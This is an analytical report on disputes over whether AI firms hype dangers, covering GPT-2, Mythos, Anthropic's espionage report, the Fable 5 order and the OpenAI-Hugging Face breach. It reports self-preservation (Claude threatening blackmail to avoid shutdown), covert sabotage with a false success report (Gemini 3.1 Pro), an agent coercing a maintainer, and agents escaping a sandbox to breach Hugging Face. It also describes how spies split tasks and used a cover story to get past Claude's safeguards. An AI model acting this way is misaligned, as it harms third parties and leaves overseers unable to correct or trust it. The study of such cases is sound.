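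OpenAI had not exaggerated GPT-2's ability, since others reproduced the model and readers found its text convincing. The feared harm did not appear, so the critics were right about GPT-2, but OpenAI was mainly wrong about the timing. In August 2019 it predicted that the problems with large models would grow, and machine-written text did become a nuisance as models improved. In The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman recalls a stream of "AI slop", AI-written security reports that were obviously wrong or low quality.

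People still cite GPT-2 partly because some of the people behind it also appear in later stories. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark put their names to the 2019 post and later co-founded Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus says they have repeated the same routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release."

Supporters cite GPT-2 as a precedent. Clark argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that people who build very powerful AI will need past examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might give future projects another option.

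### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, which reported that in a staged test the model had sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

Palat's *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* describes a version of the test from that year. Claude had access to the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Some messages indicated that the company would soon shut Claude down, and suggested that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. The researchers also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Claude often resorted to blackmail, threatening to reveal the affair in up to 96% of cases. That figure comes from a wider study that Anthropic published after the system card, in which models from other companies also misbehaved.

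Sceptics can object that the researchers contrived this result by giving the model a threat, a secret and a person to blackmail. This is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast, because the figure measures how often Claude chose blackmail in a situation built to tempt it, which real office assistants may almost never face. The objection is weaker against the finding itself, because the set-up did not force the model to act as it did. Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model, never attempted blackmail in Anthropic's tests of this kind.

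Anthropic's explanation partly supports the sceptics. Its researchers first suspected they had accidentally rewarded the behaviour in post-training, the later stage in which a company shapes how a model responds. They now think it came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and that post-training made it neither worse nor better. Claude may therefore have been acting out a familiar story. But a real blackmail threat would harm its victim just as much if the model had learned the idea from fiction.

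To fix the problem, Anthropic first trained Claude on examples of good behaviour, which helped only a little. It had more success with training that explained why some responses are right, and with scenarios in which a human faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These scenarios differed from the blackmail test, so Claude probably hadn't just memorised the right answers. Still, a perfect score on a test the company knows well doesn't show how a model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

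*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in models from six companies. One of the researchers was Bowman, who had criticised the GPT-2 decision and now works at Anthropic. In one invented scenario, a model working as a research agent in an AI laboratory objected to an experiment, but the project's leader overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the approved file with a file of zeros so that the experiment would change nothing, then reported success. It admitted the swap only when the leader asked directly whether it had used the approved file.

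Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, one acted covertly in a single run, and the other ten never did in 200 runs. Many of these models interfered without permission but told the team. All the models faced the same scenario, so the artificial set-up can't fully explain Gemini's secret sabotage.

Lynch and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about such comparisons. They deliberately searched for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model might only mean that they had not found the version in which it would fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test, and a model that detects a possible test may behave differently in real work.

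The team also mentions a real event that resembles the blackmail test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. One incident is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, but it shows that an agent can try to coerce someone without a researcher setting up the scenario.

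Nothing in the evidence suggests that Anthropic exaggerated what Opus 4 did, but treating the 96% figure as a measure of the danger to real executives would exaggerate the harm. The result would be an odd advertisement, because few companies want an email assistant that might blackmail their staff.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that only a handpicked group of companies would get it. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting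 to it.

Anthropic's plan, called Project Glasswing, was to let defenders fix their software first. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic intended to release similar models widely once it had developed safeguards and tested them on a less dangerous model.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using "fear-based marketing" to promote Mythos. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared it to building a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million, though he accepted that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman had an obvious interest in belittling a rival's product, so his own company's conduct is better evidence than his remarks. Axios had reported on the day Mythos was announced that OpenAI was preparing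 a similar model for a small group of companies, and OpenAI soon restricted access to a security tool of its own.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport argued on technical grounds that Mythos looked like steady progress, not a "nightmarish leap". Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 exploitable flaws. It scored 66.6% on a well-known security benchmark, and Mythos scored 83.1%. Newport also cited an experiment in which small, cheap models spotted a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. But a reader pointed out that the experimenters had shown these models the faulty code, often with hints. Finding the flaw in a full codebase is much harder.

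Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer software curl, had a better test, because someone ran Mythos on curl's code and he could judge every result. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) stressed that the title meant one vulnerability, "singular". It was of low severity, and four other problems Mythos reported turned out not to be vulnerabilities. In a passage reposted on bubbles.town, Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing".

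Stenberg knows the code and had no model to sell, so his opinion deserves weight. But curl's developers had already used several AI scanners, so the test measured only what Mythos could find that those scanners had not. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities, one of high severity, without naming who or what had found them. If many of these were already in the code in May, both Mythos and the earlier scanners had missed them.

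*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, resolves much of this dispute by separating two skills. An attacker must first find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make a system do something it shouldn't. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

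Some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that they were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos. Others relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum, so even a large difference in skill would barely show. Epoch AI thinks the benchmark Newport cited has this problem.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

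| Test | Who reported the result | Other model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts | Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 2 | 181 |
| Reproducing known flaws in real software | Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | AISI | Opus 4.6: 16 | 22 |
| Lead over the trend on about fifteen benchmarks | Epoch AI | GPT-5.5: about 3 months | About 7 months |

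AISI also said it could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10.

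It is less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. Kroah-Hartman had noticed AI security reports change abruptly even before the Mythos announcement, which suggests that older models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage may mostly be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. A fair comparison would give Mythos and an older model the same code and the same budget.

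The charge that Anthropic exaggerated the model's ability therefore doesn't hold for exploiting flaws, but it is still unresolved for finding them. The "thousands" of flaws in Anthropic's announcement were its weakest evidence of a leap in ability, because the number found depended so much on how hard people looked.

Some of the coverage can fairly be accused of exaggerating the harm. In a New York Times column that Newport quotes, Thomas Friedman wrote that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist could hack any major infrastructure system. AISI had shown only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

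Marcus thought later events showed that the warning was a bluff. In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a Mythos model to paying customers with added guardrails, and Marcus said "the world has not ended". But Anthropic had said in April that it would release such models once it had safeguards, and it spent the weeks before the release helping defenders fix flaws, so the lack of a disaster is weak evidence that the warning was a bluff.

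The warning about Claude Mythos, unlike the one about GPT-2, does not seem to have come years too early. Epoch AI judged in June that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

### Does danger sell?

The programmer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but he expected that Anthropic's caution over Mythos was justified. Both claims can be true, and the argument that warnings help sell a model is more convincing if it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Buyers are sceptical of ordinary boasts, but they may take a warning more seriously because it seems to go against the company's interests. Newspapers that would ignore a new product will report a new threat. Limiting access also makes the product look exclusive. A company can get these benefits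 from a true warning by publicising the most frightening things its model can do.

Project Glasswing fits this account fairly well. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced, so the credits were both a gift to defenders and a free trial. But Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and gave up two months of general sales. Outsiders can't tell how much those sales would have been worth, so it is hard to judge how costly a signal the delay was.

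The evidence that fear raised money is weak. Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) lists the company's filing for an initial public offering among the events of the same six months. But investors may have valued the model's skill, which AISI and Epoch AI confirmed, rather than the alarm about it. Separating the two would require knowing what investors were thinking, or finding an equally capable model that a similar company launched without a warning. Stan's timeline also ends with the US government shutting down Anthropic's leading models, an outcome a company is unlikely to seek before selling shares to the public.

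Defenders of the companies reply that most technology executives play down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. If frightening people were a reliable way to sell AI, these companies would presumably do it too. But they already had billions of dollars in sales and more to lose from regulation, while a young company may gain more from attention.

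Fear may also drive customers away. Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The columnist partly blames the companies' own warnings and contrasts them with the iPhone launch, when Steve Jobs did not dwell on what phones might do to attention spans. This is a good argument about chatbots for the general public, but it is less convincing for Mythos, whose first customers were security teams already worried about hackers.

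Some of the warnings are also older than the products. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not yet exist, so he cannot have been advertising one of its models. The post is reasonable evidence that his concern was sincere, although a cynic could answer that he co-founded OpenAI later that year and that a great danger made the new laboratory seem more important. The post doesn't help us judge a particular announcement, because someone who has feared AI for years may be quicker to see a new model as proof of the danger.

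## Reports read as lobbying, by companies and by governments

A frightening report can help a company get a law passed, even if it attracts no customers. Critics suspected Anthropic of this kind of lobbying when it published a report on November 13, 2025, about spies who had used its model Claude. Governments faced a similar suspicion in 2026, when American officials forced two AI models off the market and accused Chinese companies of copying other models.

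### The spies who used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

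The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They built software that split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked innocent in isolation. They also told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Claude then searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in.

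Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. This percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude's share was about 96% of the total time. But humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter public summary.

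The report also contains facts that an advertiser might have left out. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Nearly all of their tools were ordinary open-source security software.

### Motive and evidence

After Anthropic published its report, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". According to The Stack, LeCun thought Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anyone can download and run these models, which are usually called open-weight when the developer releases the trained weights but not everything used to make them.

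The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports this charge alongside a similar one from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was responding to the company's support for state and federal regulation in October 2025, a month before the espionage report, so his remark is not evidence of whether the report was accurate.

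Security specialists had a different complaint, that Anthropic published no technical markers of the attack. Reports on hacking campaigns usually list these markers, such as web domains the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. A security researcher who writes as djnn complained that little of the report was verifiable, and a consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack contrasted it with a report from the previous month in which the security firm Volexity accused a China-linked group of using AI and included such markers.

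PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes two more critics. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and wondered why Claude obeyed the spies so readily when it often frustrated him. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence accepted that AI sped up attacks for a tiny fraction of adversaries, but thought the campaign mostly showed familiar trends.

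| Critic | Complaint | What it concerns | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Anthropic wants rules that would eliminate open models | Motive | The rules Anthropic asks for |
| Sacks | Anthropic spreads fear to capture regulation | Motive | Its lobbying, and the likely effect on rivals |
| djnn, Tentler | Outsiders can check very little | Evidence | Logs, technical markers or victims' accounts |
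| Rudis | The attack changed little | Importance | Comparison with similar attacks carried out without AI |

The complaint about evidence was well founded, because the public had no way to check who the attackers were or how much of the work Claude had done. Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate, so some defenders may have received more than the public did, which could have protected the victims. Readers also had an earlier reason to doubt the company's claims. In 2024 its security chief had said a Claude model could identify complex vulnerabilities, but a researcher pointed out that the model appeared to have invented the one in the security chief's example.

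Anthropic corrected one error in its public summary within a day. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, when the AI had made thousands in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". The error remained in news coverage such as TechRepublic's *Anthropic* after the correction. The summary also applied the figure of 80 to 90% to the whole campaign, while the full report applied it to tactical operations. Anthropic did not mention that difference in its list of edits to the summary, and it added no logs or markers there.

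Later events show that such an attack is possible, but not that this one happened as Anthropic described. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports a June warning from leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. In September 2026 Anthropic published another report on misuse, which the threat catalogue Malpedia tags with 37 numbered groups. But Mythos Preview was newer than any model the spies could have used, and further reports from Anthropic are not independent evidence for its first one.

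### What Anthropic asked lawmakers for

The call for regulation came from Murphy. Anthropic did not ask for legislation in its espionage report. It called for companies to share information about threats and invest in safeguards, and advised security teams to try AI for defence. A reader looking for self-interest would find more of a sales pitch in the report than a policy request.

A company can lobby separately, so a better test of LeCun's charge is what Anthropic wanted done about open models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2026 that he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed.

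Rules that apply equally to open and closed models could still be harder on open ones. A company that runs its own model can add a safeguard after release, but one that has published the weights can't recall the copies, and users can sometimes remove the guardrails. Developers of open models would find it harder to show that their safeguards were sufficient, which would suit Anthropic because it sells access to closed models. But someone with no stake in the industry might propose the same test, since a dangerous model is harder to control once anyone can download it. The proposal is consistent with both LeCun's suspicion and a sincere worry about safety.

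Companies may ask for different things in private than they do in public. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobbied every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models. This supports suspicion of the industry, but the source was anonymous and "or their allies" could cover many people. It isn't evidence about Anthropic in particular.

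In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices reached the press, giving a better view of the company's private lobbying. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards, based on an independent evaluator's assessment. It would also override some state AI safety laws. Its risk threshold came from California law.

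Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He also worried that the government might have no source of information inside a laboratory except an evaluator the laboratory had chosen. To him, the draft looked like a decision to put business interests first.

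Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended using courts to guard against abuse of a substantial power. But he agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He also said the company would revise the language on state laws and that it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold. He added that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz did not think the draft offered such a standard.

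The leak is evidence against the accusation that Anthropic was frightening people to win harsh rules. A company with that aim would be unlikely to draft a bill that critics said would make it too hard for the government to block a model. But the leak gives some support to another version of the lobbying accusation, that Anthropic wants mild federal rules to replace a growing number of state ones. That would also benefit its competitors, so it looks more like an industry protecting itself than one firm shutting out rivals.

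People who suspect capture need to say whether a strict bill or a lenient one would be evidence of it. If both count as proof, nothing Anthropic could propose would disprove the charge. In any case, Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that the company has moved policy away from the public interest. A self-interested draft bill may show what the company intends, but it can't show that policy has moved.

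### What the sceptics stand to gain

LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake in regulation, because it had released open-weight models and would lose from rules against them. However, he was reportedly preparing to leave the company when he criticised Anthropic.

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, as Perrigo describes, many companies feared that the government would restrict open-weight models, and within days they published a letter urging it not to ban them. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia signed the letter, OpenAI and Google added their names later, and Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia then led dozens of companies in founding the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so it gains when more organisations run their own models.

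Many smaller firms depend on open models made by others. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites an estimate that Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. It adds that most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese open-weight models somewhere. Sequoia invests in start-ups, so it too has an interest in their access to cheap models.

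The sceptics can have these interests and still be right. Hugging Face, which has long promoted open-source AI, said that a closed model had refused to help it investigate the break-in and that it had detected the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model. This account suits its business, but others can test the claim about refusal by giving similar logs to several closed models. The security specialists had less obvious reasons to play down the espionage report, since their industry usually gains when customers are frightened. Their criticism was also more useful, because they named the information that would have changed their minds.

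### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

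The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, and the formal order arrived a few hours later.

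The government did not publish its evidence, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted soon afterwards that it had not released the order, the reason for it or its legal basis either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As far as Anthropic could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

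One outsider, Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, had seen the Amazon report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". Anthropic had shown her the report, so the choice of reviewer was not entirely independent. But her judgement fits the tests in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in which many weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

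Many people read the June order as political. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

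Others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company calls its product a munition in every press release, a government will eventually believe it.

There is some evidence that officials were sincerely worried. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having links to China. If that report is right, the jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

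Amazon's role also makes a purely commercial explanation less likely, because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if Anthropic did badly. Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the level set by Mythos. That would justify singling out Anthropic if the jailbreak had unlocked abilities at that level, but Anthropic's tests suggest that it had not. The government could have answered this objection by publishing its reasoning.

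The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was in a poor position to keep fighting the government.

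Anthropic's warnings had led to a rule that stopped it selling its best models while its rivals kept selling theirs, so if the warnings were meant to win favourable rules, they had failed. The settlement was more favourable to Anthropic. The company began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and hoped the scale would help form the basis of rules for the whole industry. A jailbreak would score low for capability gain if it unlocked only what weaker models can already do, which Anthropic says was true of the jailbreak that led to the ban. This criterion is sensible, because such a jailbreak adds little danger, but a sceptic could fairly object to companies writing the standard by which a government would judge them.

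### The advisory on Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint warning about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms of use. The agencies acknowledge that distillation can be legitimate, but they call it the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

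In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they were victims of distillation. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. A White House memo repeated the charge in April. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop its new model, Kimi K3. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *White House’s Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* complained that he had offered no evidence.

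The September advisory was much more specific. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the alleged methods, which included fake accounts, intermediaries that removed identifying data, and automatic switching to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role and wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

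Specific claims are easier to disprove than vague ones, which makes them somewhat more credible, but confirming these would require account records that the American laboratories hold. The laboratories had also pressed policymakers to act against copying. If the agencies relied largely on data from those companies, the advisory adds less to the companies' own accusations than the backing of three agencies might suggest. Intelligence agencies may have had other sources too, but readers can't see or assess them.

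China read the advisory as protectionism. Its commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press (2026). The ministry also said distillation was common practice and accused Washington of double standards. The advisory appeared shortly before planned talks between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already described the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls.

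CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that in July the ministry had flatly denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but together they weaken the ministry's defence, because the second would be a more natural argument for someone who accepted that the copying had happened. The charge of double standards has more force, because American laboratories face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

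The more important dispute is about how much the copying helped. If distillation is the core of China's progress, as the agencies maintain, blocking it should slow Chinese companies considerably. On the day of the advisory, Bessent said that because the Chinese distilled American models, they could "never get ahead of us". But Ball, who by July was working for OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. OpenAI, which says it is a victim of distillation, would gain from stronger action against the practice, so his doubt deserves more weight than a denial from Moonshot would. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

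An accusation can also become a statement of fact when others repeat it. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards added an entry on the advisory, *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), with a summary written by AI. The entry begins by reporting that American agencies "have accused" the companies, but its next sentence refers to "this industrial-scale theft".

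## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and its rival readings

When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, critics accused it of advertising, of carelessness and of saying too little. Arguments like these usually rest on one company's word, but Hugging Face had its own logs and OpenAI later published a long and often unflattering technical report, which makes it possible to check much of what people said in July.

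### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI trains and tests AI agents in sandboxes. For many tasks it had cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but it let them fetch software from an internal store. The trouble began on May 12, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. They did not have to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By May 26 some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

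Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled OpenAI's next security incident, in July, apparently did not know the board existed.

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an 898-task test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They also found that agents in the test were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

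The agents became so active that the store crashed on July 4. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and set up a new store. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents were on the internet again.

### The break-in and the two announcements

Most of the agents behind the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold. When they got stuck on ExploitGym tasks, they looked for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

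Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, was the first public account of the breach. It described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish over a weekend. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions, and both suggestions were wrong. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) shows that the breach was national news before anyone had named OpenAI.

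OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. The staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's discovery that it was the attacker to this exchange. OpenAI published its notice on July 21.

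Hugging Face and the press had already drawn attention to the break-in before OpenAI published its notice. Hugging Face also had a server name that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have expected to stay anonymous for long. The notice is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI wanted publicity.

### What came out afterwards, and when

On July 23 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions about the incident, saying the company was still investigating. The next day a spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026).

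Hugging Face released details more quickly than OpenAI. On July 28 it published a post-mortem based on about 17,600 recovered actions, a figure quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The post-mortem ran to 23 pages when a reporter for Fortune (2026) printed it, while OpenAI's accompanying update had seven bullet points. Willison (2026) called the post-mortem "extremely detailed" and said OpenAI had yet to explain how its agent left the sandbox.

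OpenAI contributed to the post-mortem. By then, Hugging Face had joined one of OpenAI's programmes and was publicly on good terms with the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The July 16 notice is therefore more independent evidence than the post-mortem, although it is much shorter.

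On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI's executives also described the message board and the trouble in early July, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). The events of late May and June 27 became public only with the technical report.

| What happened | When insiders knew | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Week of July 13 | July 16 | A few days |
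| OpenAI links its own models to the break-in | July 20 | July 21 | 1 day |
| Agents take control of OpenAI's software store | July 5 | August 5 | 31 days |
| Staff trace an alert to the message board and let the test continue | June 27 | August 26 | 60 days |
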